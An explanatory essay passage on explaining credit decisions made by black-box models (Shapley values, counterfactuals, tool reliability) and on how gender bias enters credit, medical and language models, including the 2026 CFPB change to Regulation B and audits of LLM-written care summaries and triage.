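A lender that uses a points scorecard can find the reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with an average. Under the CFPB's commentary, this can be the average for applicants who only just passed or the average for all applicants. The reasons are the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below that average.

Take the 45-year-old from the earlier example, who uses 60% of her credit limit, has one late payment and scores 15. The lender refuses anyone with 10 points or more. The averages here are invented:

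| Input | Her points | Average of those who only just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit utilisation | 6 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| Any past late payment | 9 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Eight or more open credit lines and loans | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| At least one real estate loan | 0 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| Age 52 or over | 0 | −0.6 | −1.0 |
| Total | 15 | 8.2 | 3.7 |

More points on this card mean higher risk, so the reasons are the inputs on which she has more points than the average. The late payment comes first under both methods, at 7.2 points above average. Her utilisation comes second, at 3 points above average, when she is compared with all applicants. It isn't a reason when she is compared with those who only just passed, because most of them had clean records and used more of their credit than she did.

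The choice matters to her because she can't undo a late payment, but she could pass by paying down her cards. A lender that used the first method could send her a notice that met the regulation but didn't mention her card balances.

So a readable model does not guarantee a useful notice. But if the applicant had the card, she wouldn't need to depend on the lender's choice of reasons, because she could work out for herself what would get her the loan.

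### Estimating reasons for a black-box model

Simple subtraction doesn't work for a black-box model, because the effect of one input can depend on the others. The most common solution comes from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the winnings of a group of players who achieve more together than apart. In 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee adapted it to machine learning in a method called SHAP, which treats the inputs as the players and the prediction as the winnings.

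The method starts with a reference applicant and replaces her details with the refused applicant's, one input at a time, recording how much the prediction changes at each step. Since the size of a step can depend on the order, it averages over every possible order. For input i, the Shapley value is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, S is a set of inputs already replaced, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the prediction after those inputs are replaced. The sum runs over every set S that does not include i. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i, and the second is the change in the prediction when i is then replaced.

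Suppose a model predicts default risk from income and credit history, and its prediction for the reference applicant is 0.10. Replacing only the reference applicant's income with the refused applicant's raises the prediction to 0.16. Replacing only the credit history raises it to 0.14, and replacing both raises it to 0.30.

| Order | Added by income | Added by credit history |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.16 − 0.10 = 0.06 | 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14 |
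| Credit history first | 0.30 − 0.14 = 0.16 | 0.14 − 0.10 = 0.04 |
| Average | 0.11 | 0.09 |

The two attributions add up to 0.20, the difference between her risk and the reference applicant's. Shapley values always account for the whole difference in this way, which is a large part of their appeal. They also give the lender a ranked list of reasons for its notice, with income first and credit history second.

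Suppose the lender refuses anyone with a risk above 0.20. Her risk would be 0.14 with the reference applicant's income and 0.16 with the reference applicant's credit history, so either change alone would get her the loan. She can't learn this from the attributions, and they could mislead her. If she subtracts each one from her risk of 0.30, she gets 0.19 without the income problem and 0.21 without the credit history problem, and would wrongly conclude that she needs a higher income to get the loan.

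The subtraction fails because half of the increase comes from the combination of her income and credit history. Her income alone adds 0.06 and her credit history alone adds 0.04, while the other 0.10 appears only when both problems are present. The Shapley method assigns 0.05 of that to each. This is a fair way to divide winnings between two players, but if the applicant fixes either problem, the whole 0.10 disappears.

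An additive model has no such combinations. Each input adds the same amount regardless of the order in which the inputs are added, so its Shapley value is the applicant's points for that input minus the reference applicant's. The CFPB's subtraction method is therefore a special case of the Shapley method, and an applicant can safely use it for additive models.

Each extra input doubles the number of possible sets, so the calculation grows quickly. A fast exact procedure exists for boosted trees. For other models, the program usually evaluates only a random sample of sets, which adds some error.

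### Telling her what would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision. The lender could tell the applicant above that it would have approved her if either her income or her credit history had matched the reference applicant's. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed such explanations in a 2018 paper as a way to inform people about automated decisions without opening the black box. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the CJEU suggested a very similar approach, which is to tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

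To find a counterfactual, a program searches for the record x′ that is closest to the applicant's record x and gets a different result:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≤ 0.20

where f is the model's predicted risk and d is a measure of distance. Someone has to choose that measure, and so decide whether €5,000 more income is a bigger change than one fewer late payment. A sensible program would also exclude changes that nobody can make, such as becoming younger.

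Once the program has found a candidate, the lender can check it by running the model on the changed record. If the predicted risk is 0.14, the statement is true of that model, however complex the model is. The statement doesn't depend on an approximation of the model, and it answers the question that the Shapley values didn't.

A true counterfactual explanation may still be poor advice. A 45-year-old who uses her whole credit limit and has never paid late scores 10 on the card, and the lender refuses her. A mortgage would take off one point and get her approved, so "take out a mortgage" is a true counterfactual explanation. Borrowers with mortgages may repay more reliably, but taking on another debt to lower her score would hardly make her a safer borrower. Partly for this reason, Vredenburgh prefers explanations based on what actually helps people repay.

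Applicants also may not be able to change one of a model's inputs without changing others, as Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan pointed out in 2020. An applicant who moves to a better-paid job raises her income but also resets her length of service, which may count against her. By the time she applies again, the lender may have retrained the model as well, and the advice it gave her may no longer hold unless the lender promises to honour it.

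A US lender probably can't send a counterfactual in place of the principal reasons. Suppose an applicant has a recent bankruptcy and high utilisation, and lower utilisation alone would have got her approved. The shortest counterfactual would leave out the bankruptcy, though it may have raised her risk more than anything else. The lender has to disclose the bankruptcy if it was a principal reason. The lender is free to add the counterfactual to the notice, and applicants would often find it the most useful part.

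### How reliable the explanations are

The choice of reference applicant affects Shapley values even more than it affects a scorecard. In the example, the reference applicant had a risk of 0.10. Suppose the lender instead picks someone with the same income as the refused applicant but a better credit history, whose risk is 0.16. The whole difference in risk, 0.14, then comes from credit history, and income is no longer a reason. If the lender picks someone with the same credit history as the refused applicant but a higher income, whose risk is 0.14, the whole difference comes from income. The lender would approve both of these people, so either could seem a reasonable choice. Lenders usually average over many reference applicants, which makes the result more stable, but they still have to decide which ones to include.

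They also have to decide how to handle correlated inputs. Replacing one input at a time can produce people who don't exist, such as a 22-year-old with thirty years of credit history, and the model may produce odd results for such records. Some versions of the method avoid this by filling in values that are realistic given the inputs already replaced. But suppose a model uses income and ignores rent, and every applicant's rent is a third of her income. Rent then reveals income exactly, so this version attributes half of income's effect to rent. A US lender that listed rent as a reason would be naming a factor the model never scored, which Regulation B forbids.

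Explanation methods can disagree about why a model refused an applicant. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four datasets, one of them on German loan applicants. The methods often disagreed about which inputs mattered most and in what order, and sometimes about whether an input had raised or lowered the prediction. Of the 25 data scientists the researchers interviewed, 21 had often come across such disagreements in their work. When the researchers showed data scientists conflicting explanations and asked how they would choose between them, in 86% of the answers they relied on a rule of thumb, such as a favourite method, or said they didn't know.

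The methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they measure slightly different things. LIME describes how the model behaves near the applicant's record, while SHAP describes how she differs from a reference. But a notice has room for about four reasons, and the applicant won't know that another method would have produced a different four. A lender could also choose whichever method gave the least embarrassing reasons.

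The most relevant tests for lenders come from FinRegLab, a US research organisation, working with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford University. Their 2022 evaluation covered explanation tools from seven companies, and some free ones, applied to models that predict whether people will fall behind on credit cards. Among other things, they tested whether the inputs a tool identified had driven the model's prediction. Some tools identified these inputs reliably, even for complex models, but others did less well. Different tools often identified different inputs for the same applicant, and no tool was best at everything.

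This supports black-box lending more than critics might expect, because it shows that a lender can test its explanations and reject bad tools. But a lender that hasn't tested its tool on its own model has little basis for telling an applicant that her notice gives the real reasons.

Yujia Chen, Raffaella Calabrese and Belen Martin-Barragan (2024) studied UK mortgages and found that both LIME and SHAP gave less stable explanations as defaults became rarer in the data. Defaults are rare in most loan portfolios, so the problem is not unusual. Blair Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) proved that for many kinds of model, including most neural networks, SHAP and similar methods may do no better than random guessing on some questions about how the model responds to a change in an input. They found that running the model repeatedly can be a better way to answer a definite question, such as whether a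 higher income would reverse a refusal. This supports giving applicants counterfactuals that the lender has checked.

All these tests assume that the lender wants accurate explanations, but a dishonest lender can design a model so that explanation methods produce misleading results.

### Whether an imperfect explanation can be enough

Rudin objected to after-the-fact explanations because they must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation agrees with the model for 90% of applicants, it is wrong about the other 10%. The lender can identify those people by comparing the explanation's outputs with the model's, but applicants for whom the explanation gives the right output for the wrong reasons are harder to identify.

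The objection is strongest against methods such as LIME, which build a simple imitation of the model. An exactly calculated Shapley value is not an imitation, and the attributions of 0.11 and 0.09 in the example are correct, though easy to misread. A single counterfactual that the lender has checked is also correct, and it can't be wrong about other applicants because it makes no claim about them. Rudin could correctly reply that it leaves almost everything about the model unexplained, but the applicant may not need the rest.

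Vredenburgh defends simplified explanations on those grounds. She accepts that a useful explanation must be both true and understandable, and that these aims conflict when the model is complex. But she argues that people usually need only the general rules, not the details of their own case. She cites an Australian government program to find people who had been overpaid benefits. It spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year, so it sent false debt notices to people with seasonal or irregular work. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could show that their notices were wrong without knowing anything more about how the program had handled their files.

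The example shows only that a short explanation can be enough when it is accurate, because the rule that campaigners publicised was the one the program used. A notice with four reasons is also incomplete, even when the lender reads them off a scorecard, but that doesn't make it false. If a notice names the wrong factor, the applicant may spend a year fixing something that made no difference.

Vredenburgh allows somewhat inaccurate rules in some cases. When an institution awards benefits by competition, she thinks it may be enough that everyone is equally well informed. She is stricter about serious harms and entitlements, where she would rule out an opaque procedure if people had no chance to learn how to satisfy it. She treats credit as an entitlement when discussing US law, so her defence of simplified explanations would not cover every black-box credit model. A lender would have to show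 that its explanations tell applicants enough to act on.

A lender with a black-box model can probably give a refused applicant enough information to correct an error or improve her next application. It can list the data it used, use a tool it has tested to identify the main factors, and add one or two counterfactuals it has run through the model. The applicant would then know most of what she could have learned from a scorecard, though she would have to trust the lender's calculations instead of doing them herself.

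Contesting a decision as unfair is harder. Suppose a woman suspects that a lender refused her because of her sex. Her notice may list high credit utilisation and a short credit history, and a man with the same file might have received the same notice. Even if those are the factors the model scored, she cannot tell from her own notice whether the lender keeps refusing one group. Vredenburgh suggests giving people free advisers, who would see many refusals and could notice such a pattern.

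## How gender bias enters a model that is never told anyone's sex

A credit model can give women worse results than their risk justifies even if it is never told anyone's sex. Other inputs may stand in for sex, the training data may contain too few women, or the label may record unequal treatment. Lenders accused of refusing women because of their sex often reply that their model doesn't know anyone's sex, but even when this is true, it doesn't show that the model treats women fairly.

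### The Apple Card complaints

In November 2019 the software entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that Goldman Sachs, which underwrote the Apple Card, had given him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. According to RAND's *Did No One Audit the Apple Card Algorithm?* (2019), when the couple asked why, they were told that it was "just the algorithm" and that the company did not know applicants' gender or marital status.

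The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated, and its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) cleared the bank of unlawful discrimination, intentional or not. The department's statisticians analysed applications from nearly 400,000 New Yorkers and found that men and women with equivalent credit characteristics got similar results. The bank could also explain its decision about everyone who had complained to the department, citing factors such as credit score, debts, income and missed payments. Couples who shared bank accounts often had different credit histories, for instance because only one of them was named on the mortgage.

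The bank could explain its credit decisions, though it had not explained them to its customers. US law required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit but not for setting low limits.

Coots and colleagues point out that if a model doesn't use sex, an auditor who adjusts for all of its inputs will find no effect of sex, because the model gives identical files identical scores. The department's analysis is good evidence that Goldman Sachs applied the same rule to men and women, but it doesn't show whether that rule overestimated women's risk. To find that out, an auditor would have to compare the bank's predictions with what borrowers later repaid. If couples tend to put the mortgage in the husband's name, a rule that rewards mortgages will favour men even though it doesn't use sex.

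### Inputs that stand in for sex

A mortgage would then be a proxy, an input that carries information about sex to a model that isn't given the applicant's sex. Other examples from the Center for Financial Inclusion are the type of phone an applicant uses and the apps she has installed.

Simple algebra shows what a proxy does. Suppose an applicant's risk of default, in percentage points, is

y = a + bx + cs

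where x is her years in her current job and s is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. Each extra year changes the risk by b, and c is the difference between a woman and a man with the same number of years. If the lender leaves out s and fits a line to x alone, the weight on x becomes

b + c × Cov(x, s)/Var(x)

Var(x) measures how much x varies, and Cov(x, s) measures how far x and s vary together. The weight stays at b only if sex makes no difference to the risk or is uncorrelated with x.

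In an invented example, half the applicants are women, a is 30 and b is −1. Women have been in their jobs for 6 years on average and men for 10, with a variance of 12 within each sex. Then Cov(x, s) is 0.5 × 0.5 × (6 − 10) = −1, and Var(x) is 12 + 0.25 × 4² = 16. The result depends on whether women are riskier or safer than men with the same job record:

| | Women riskier (c = 4) | Women safer (c = −4) |
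|---|---|---|
| Shift in the weight | 4 × (−1)/16 = −0.25 | −4 × (−1)/16 = 0.25 |
| New weight on years in job | −1.25 | −0.75 |
| Average woman (6 years): actual risk | 28% | 20% |
| Average woman: predicted risk | 26.5% | 21.5% |
| Average man (10 years): actual risk | 20% | 20% |
| Average man: predicted risk | 21.5% | 18.5% |

If women are riskier, the model penalises a short job record more than it should, because a short record makes it more likely that the applicant is a woman. Job records alone would put the average woman's risk 4 points above the average man's, but the model puts it 5 points above. It has recovered a quarter of the effect of sex without having sex as an input. It also overestimates the risk of a man with 6 years in his job, predicting 26.5% when his actual risk is 24%.

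In a linear model, the share recovered equals the share of the variation in sex that the inputs explain. That share is 25% here, but it could be much higher with hundreds of inputs. If women's extra risk came from past mistreatment, such as higher interest rates that made their loans harder to repay, the model would pass part of that disadvantage on to new applicants.

If women are safer borrowers, the proxy helps them, because a short job record suggests that the applicant is a woman. But it only partly makes up for not knowing the applicant's sex, so the model still overestimates women's risk. Suppose the lender refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 20%, which means anyone with less than 8 years in a job. It will refuse women with 6 or 7 years, whose actual risk is within the limit, and approve men with 8 or 9, whose actual risk is above it. A stronger proxy would help these women,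 although warnings about proxies usually suggest the opposite.

Some loan files reveal more about sex than others. *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari, 2026) used a public dataset of 30,000 Taiwanese credit card customers to train models to predict each customer's sex from the other inputs. The best model reached an AUC of 0.65, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The models did better with age and marital status among the inputs than with financial data alone.

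Navya and colleagues conclude that removing sex from a model is a fundamentally flawed strategy, but their evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. An AUC of 0.65 means that a model could recover sex only weakly, and it doesn't show that a credit model does so or that this harms women. Their credit models passed the usual fairness tests, but age affected the predictions for women and men differently, which they take as a sign that the tests miss hidden bias. That difference could also arise because the men and women in the data differ in age.

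### What happens when a lender may not use sex

Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, used data from Home Credit, an international consumer lender, to test the effect of such bans. They simulated one lender under three kinds of law. Under Singapore's law, the lender could collect applicants' sex and use it in the model. Under EU and Canadian law, it could collect the information but not use it in the model, and under US law it could do neither.

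Ovchinnikov reports in INSEAD Knowledge's *How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias* that keeping sex from the model increased discrimination about 2.8 times and reduced profit by about 0.25%. He explains that women were better borrowers than men with the same work experience, but had less experience on average. A rule that treated men and women with the same experience alike therefore turned away women who would have repaid.

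The researchers also trained a second model, where collecting data on sex was legal, to guess each applicant's sex from the rest of the file. It was right up to 91% of the time. Using these guesses as a deliberate proxy for actual sex reduced discrimination against women by almost 70% and raised profit by 0.15%.

This was a simulation on one company's data, and "2.8 times" doesn't give the size of the gap. The researchers measured discrimination by comparing the shares of approved men and of approved women who repaid. These shares can differ even when a lender judges everyone's risk correctly, for the same reason that default rates can.

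But Coots and colleagues found the same pattern in real loans. When they added sex to their reconstruction of the lending platform's model, it stopped overestimating women's risk. They estimate that this change would raise women's approval rate by 1.5 percentage points and lower men's by 0.5, but US law forbids lenders from using sex this way. Adding protected characteristics also wouldn't help every disadvantaged group. The original model underestimated the risk of Black borrowers, and the version with race and sex would have lowered their approval rate by 3 percentage points.

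### A liver score that left out sex

Medicine has a well-documented case of the same fault. Since 2002, US hospitals have ranked patients waiting for a liver by MELD, a score that predicts death within three months. Its original formula is

MELD = 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.20 × ln(INR) + 6.43

INR measures how slowly the blood clots. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, as they often do in severe liver disease. It comes from muscle, and women have less muscle on average, so a woman usually has a lower level than a man whose kidneys are failing as badly.

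Suppose a man and a woman are equally ill and differ only in their creatinine, which is 1.5 for him and 1.2 for her. Her score is 9.57 × ln(1.5/1.2) = 2.1 points lower, so he is ahead of her for the next liver. In 2020 Jayme Locke and colleagues reported that women on the US list were 8.6% more likely than men to die waiting and 14.4% less likely to get a liver from a deceased donor. The score was only part of the reason, since women are also smaller and many donated livers don't fit them.

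Ray Kim and colleagues published a revised score, MELD 3.0, in 2021, and the US transplant system adopted it in July 2023. The new score gives women an extra 1.33 points, which the researchers calculated by adding sex to the model and fitting it to patients' deaths. It also includes albumin, a protein made by the liver, and changes the other weights. In tests on past patients, it moved a net 8.8% of those who died on the waiting list into a higher priority group.

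The extra points are an average for all women, so they don't fully correct the score for some. With a normal albumin level, the new weight on creatinine is 11.14, and the woman in the example would be 2.5 points behind without the extra points and about 1.2 behind with them. The correction was possible because doctors may use a patient's sex. A US lender that found the same fault in its credit model could not lawfully add points for women.

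### Training data with too few women

A shortage of women in the training data makes this problem worse. Ovchinnikov puts the average share of women among past borrowers worldwide at about 20%. Suppose 20% of men and 16% of women with five years' work experience would default, and a fifth of the borrowers with that experience are women. A model trained without data on sex will predict the average default rate for both, which is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 16 = 19.2%. It overestimates women's risk by 3.2 percentage points and underestimates men's by only 0.8.

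With equal numbers of men and women, the model would learn 18% and be wrong by 2 percentage points for both. Balancing the data spreads the error more evenly but doesn't remove it. Kelley and colleagues found that such balancing reduced discrimination but somewhat lowered profit or accuracy, because the lender also approved more men who then defaulted.

A different problem can arise when a model that reads images is trained on too few women to learn what a disease looks like in them. In 2020 Agostina Larrazabal and colleagues trained neural networks on two large public collections of chest X-rays, varying the share of women from none to all. The networks did worse on whichever sex was underrepresented in the training data. Even when 25% of the training sample was women, the networks did significantly worse on women than those trained on a balanced sample.

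Later work suggests that collecting more X-rays of women isn't enough to remove the bias. Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reported in 2021 that networks trained on three large collections were more likely to give a clean result to a sick woman than to a sick man, although women made up a large minority of the patients. The gap was often wider for women who also belonged to another underserved group, such as Hispanic women. Mélanie Bernhardt, Charles Jones and Ben Glocker replied in 2022 that errors in the labels and differences in how common each disease was could produce such gaps, so the networks themselves might not be the cause.

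In 2023 Nina Weng and colleagues tested whether the gaps in accuracy between the sexes arise because breast tissue obscures the lungs on an X-ray. Neither cropping the tissue out of the images nor balancing the sexes in the training data closed the gaps, and which sex the networks diagnosed more accurately depended on the image collection. In 2024 Yuzhe Yang and colleagues found that methods for closing such gaps worked on data like the training data but often failed on images from other hospitals. In 2025 Yang and other colleagues reported that a newer model, trained on images together with radiologists' written reports, still missed disease in underserved groups more often than radiologists did, and its miss rates were highest in groups such as Black women. The gaps have persisted through several generations of models, and nobody has found a single cause.

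### Labels that record unequal treatment

A model can also learn a false difference between men and women because the recorded outcomes are wrong. A similar error affected Black patients when a hospital programme used cost as a stand-in for need. Amazon built a program to rate job applications and trained it on data that was mostly about men. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the program marked women down even after the company had removed names and gender. Because Amazon had the gender data to check, it noticed the bias before using the program on real applicants.

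Heart attacks show how large the error in a medical label can be. Doctors diagnose them partly by measuring troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. Healthy women have less of it than healthy men, but hospitals long used the same threshold for both. In 2015 Anoop Shah and colleagues re-examined 1,126 patients with suspected heart attacks, using a more sensitive test and a lower threshold for women:

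| | Diagnosed with the older test | Diagnosed with the newer test and separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 11% | 22% |
| Men | 19% | 21% |

The older diagnoses record heart attacks in women arriving with chest pain little more than half as often as in men, although the true rates are about equal. A model trained on these diagnoses would learn part of this false difference even if sex were not among its inputs, because height and haemoglobin differ between men and women and, by the formula above, the weights on them would reflect it. As in the cost case, an auditor who checked the predictions only against the recorded diagnoses would miss the fault.

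### Why nobody notices

The people who could test a model for gender bias often don't know anyone's sex. The test is easy and, according to the Center for Financial Inclusion, requires only each borrower's sex and score and whether they defaulted. But Regulation B generally forbids US lenders to ask about sex, except when they are testing their own compliance or making home loans, for which they must collect the information for monitoring.

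For other loans, auditors usually guess each applicant's sex from their first name, and wrong guesses make any gap between men and women look smaller. If an auditor has equal numbers of men and women and guesses wrong for 10% of each, a real gap of 4 points will appear as 3.2.

A lender also has little commercial reason to look for this bias. In the study by Coots and colleagues, adding race and sex raised the model's AUC only from 0.665 to 0.667. A team that judged its model by overall accuracy would see almost no difference between a version that overcharged women and one that didn't.

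Even when someone finds a fault, fixing it may be nobody's job. Cynthia Moylan and colleagues reported in 2008 that, since the MELD formula was introduced, women on the US liver list had become more likely than men to die or grow too ill for a transplant. The formula wasn't corrected until 15 years later. It was public the whole time, so opacity can't explain the delay.

Women's World Banking, a non-profit that works to improve women's access to finance, audited three lenders' credit models and found them "mostly fair". A model without sex among its inputs therefore doesn't necessarily treat women badly. But three lenders are a small sample, and those willing to be audited may be fairer than the rest.

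Complexity also makes the bias harder to detect. An applicant's income, line of work and employment history can together reveal a lot about her sex, even if each reveals little on its own. A boosted-tree model or a neural network can respond to the combination without any single input looking suspicious.

### Readable models with the same faults

The evidence on whether lenders should avoid complex models is mixed. Kelley and colleagues found that machine learning models discriminated less than logistic regression, which is much easier to interpret. Leaving out sex biased the regression directly, through the shift in weights described above. It biased the machine learning models by changing how the training procedure built and selected inputs.

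In *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2024) tested models on 1,000 German loans, 310 of them to women. They checked whether each model rated men and women as good borrowers at rates that differed by more than chance would explain, and applied several other fairness standards. With sex removed from the inputs, most of the models passed, but a neural network failed. If it treated the sexes alike, a difference that large would arise by chance only about once in a hundred times.

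A single decision tree passed the fairness tests. The researchers then trained a second tree with slightly different settings, such as a smaller maximum number of successive splits. It classified 79.0% of borrowers correctly, compared with 81.5% for the first, and failed nearly every fairness test. Anyone can read a decision tree, and a lender following normal industry practice could have chosen either one.

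Hurlin and colleagues also offer a way to find which inputs are responsible. They give every applicant the same value for one input, such as savings, and repeat the test. If the difference between men and women is no longer significant, that input contributed to it. They found six such inputs in the second tree. Five were ordinary, such as savings and credit history. The sixth was whether the applicant had a telephone, which had little correlation with sex or default, so someone reading the tree would have had no obvious reason to suspect it. Fixing one input at a well-chosen value was sometimes enough for the model to pass the test with little loss of accuracy. The method needs only the model's outputs, so it also works on black-box models.

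These results need some caution because the women in the data defaulted more often than the men (35% compared with 28%), so a difference in ratings might reflect a difference in risk. With only 310 women, passing the test is also weak evidence that there was no difference. The researchers also trained and tested the models on the same loans, though they later repeated this on a larger dataset with separate samples for training and testing.

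Most of the faults described here could therefore occur in a readable model. MELD was readable, with three inputs and a published formula. A points scorecard trained on biased labels or on too few women would be wrong in the same way as a neural network. The exception is bias that depends on a combination of inputs, which an additive model can't represent. Readability helps most when an input, such as marital status, is questionable in itself. There is no readable model of similar accuracy to compare with the chest X-ray models.

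### What US law still forbids

US law recognises two kinds of discrimination in lending. Disparate treatment means deliberately treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means that a rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage without mentioning the group, even if nobody intended it. A model without sex among its inputs will rarely involve disparate treatment, so most of the bias described above could break the law only as disparate impact.

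In April 2026 the CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B, which had recognised it under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act since 1977. The change took effect on 21 July. The regulation now reads: "The Act does not provide that the 'effects test' applies". Lenders still may not use a neutral-looking input as a proxy with the intention of favouring or disadvantaging a protected group, but when a training program has picked the proxies, there may be no such intention to prove.

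The CFPB's main reason is that the Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" sex and other characteristics, a phrase the agency concludes doesn't refer to the effects of an action, according to KPMG's summary (2026). The agency was also carrying out an April 2025 executive order against disparate-impact liability. It expects lower compliance costs for lenders, who may pass some of the savings on to borrowers, but it had no data to estimate those savings, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office. The CFPB acknowledged that some consumers may have less legal protection or find credit harder to get.

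Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, sets out the legal objections in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. In 1971 the Supreme Court interpreted the employment discrimination law to cover discriminatory effects, and congressional committees wrote that they wanted the same approach for credit. Congress has since amended the Act several times without objecting to the old regulation.

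The wording of the credit statute is the weakest part of the critics' case. When the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims about housing in 2015, it relied partly on the Fair Housing Act's phrase about making a home "otherwise" unavailable, which refers to a result. The credit statute has no equivalent phrase. The critics' argument from history is stronger, since the committee reports are explicit and regulators of both parties followed them for almost fifty years. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the question for credit, and since 2024 judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

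Two lawsuits may settle it. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued the CFPB in Washington, D.C., in May 2026, arguing that the rule conflicts with the Act and that the agency took shortcuts in adopting it. On 29 October the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community development groups filed a second suit in federal district court in Boston. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents them, announced the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). These plaintiffs also challenge two other parts of the rule, which narrow the ban on discouraging applicants and restrict lending programmes for disadvantaged groups.

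Other federal agencies have done the same. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August, Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. Borrowers can still bring such claims about mortgages under the Fair Housing Act, but that law doesn't cover ordinary credit cards or personal loans.

For those, a woman has to rely on state law or persuade a court to reject the CFPB's reading. According to NCLC, New York, New Jersey, California, Illinois and Massachusetts have strong statutes, and New York's regulator has reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful there. In September, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance affirming that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination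 Protections*).

The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down one of these state rules, New Jersey's new one, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids, according to *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026). The lending platform's model presents a similar conflict over sex. The most direct way to stop it overestimating women's risk would be to give it their sex, which remains illegal. Yet the CFPB now reads the federal credit statute as allowing the overestimate.

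## Looking for gender bias inside a model

Researchers can now find where a language model represents a person's gender, change that representation partway through the calculation and see whether the output changes. This is a partial exception to premise 4 of the argument, that no one understands how a black-box model reaches its outputs. This method matters most for models that process free text. A lender can drop the column for sex from a loan file, but names and pronouns appear throughout a CV or a set of care notes.

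### Swapping the gender in a text

An auditor can look for this kind of bias without inside access by reversing the gender in a text and comparing the model's outputs. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, did this with social workers' short accounts of the needs of 617 older people receiving care from a London council. Rickman, a researcher at the London School of Economics, used a language model to write a second version of each account with the gender reversed. The study excluded pairs whose sentences no longer had the same number of words, and accounts that would make no sense after the change, such as those mentioning a mastectomy.

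Four models then summarised both versions at six different length limits, which produced 29,616 summaries. Llama 3, a 2024 model from Meta, showed no significant difference between men and women on any measure. Google's Gemma, from the same year, did:

| Words in Gemma's summaries | Female version | Male version |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |
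| "Unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "Disabled" | 1 | 18 |

In one pair of summaries, the man's listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned only "health complications" after a fall. Gemma mostly omitted details about women rather than inventing them about men. Rickman checked all four models' summaries for 54 medical terms and found 18 invented diagnoses in about 1.6 million opportunities.

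The gap in physical health terms is under 5%, and Rickman didn't test whether it would change anyone's care. But care managers use such notes to judge how urgent a case is, so a consistent difference could matter. A council could use this result to choose Llama 3 without understanding how either model works. The council should first test Llama 3 on the kind of text it plans to summarise, because Rickman cites other research that found higher gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised Wikipedia content.

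The largest medical test of this kind appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), the researchers gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups about six to seven times as often as for others.

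*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version with 500 cases, gives the example of a 45-year-old who had hurt their lower back lifting a heavy box. With no background given, most of the models answered that the patient didn't need a mental health assessment. At least five of the nine changed their answer when the patient was described as transgender, and two doctors who reviewed such cases found no clinical reason for the change. The same happened when the patient was described as heterosexual, so mentioning sexuality at all may have been part of the cause. The gender effects that Omar and colleagues emphasise concern transgender patients, so they provide little evidence of how the models treat women compared with men.

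Newer models haven't clearly fixed the problem. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on GPT-5 in *New Model, Old Risks?* and found that it did no better than GPT-4o and seemed worse on several measures. A later audit, *Decision-Architecture Dependence and Patient-Gender-Conditioned Allocation in Large-Language-Model-Assisted Nursing Allocation*, had DeepSeek V4 Pro, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose between a male and a female nurse. For technical tasks they chose the man exactly half the time, but only because they always chose the candidate labelled A. For intimate care they chose the man only 25% of the time, though a patient's wishes may be a good reason for that.

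### Bias that the written reasoning leaves out

An output test can easily miss bias because it covers only the prompts that somebody tries, as Karvonen and Marks (2025) showed in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They gave language models real CVs, changing only the name and pronouns, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate. In this simple set-up, the models treated the groups almost alike.

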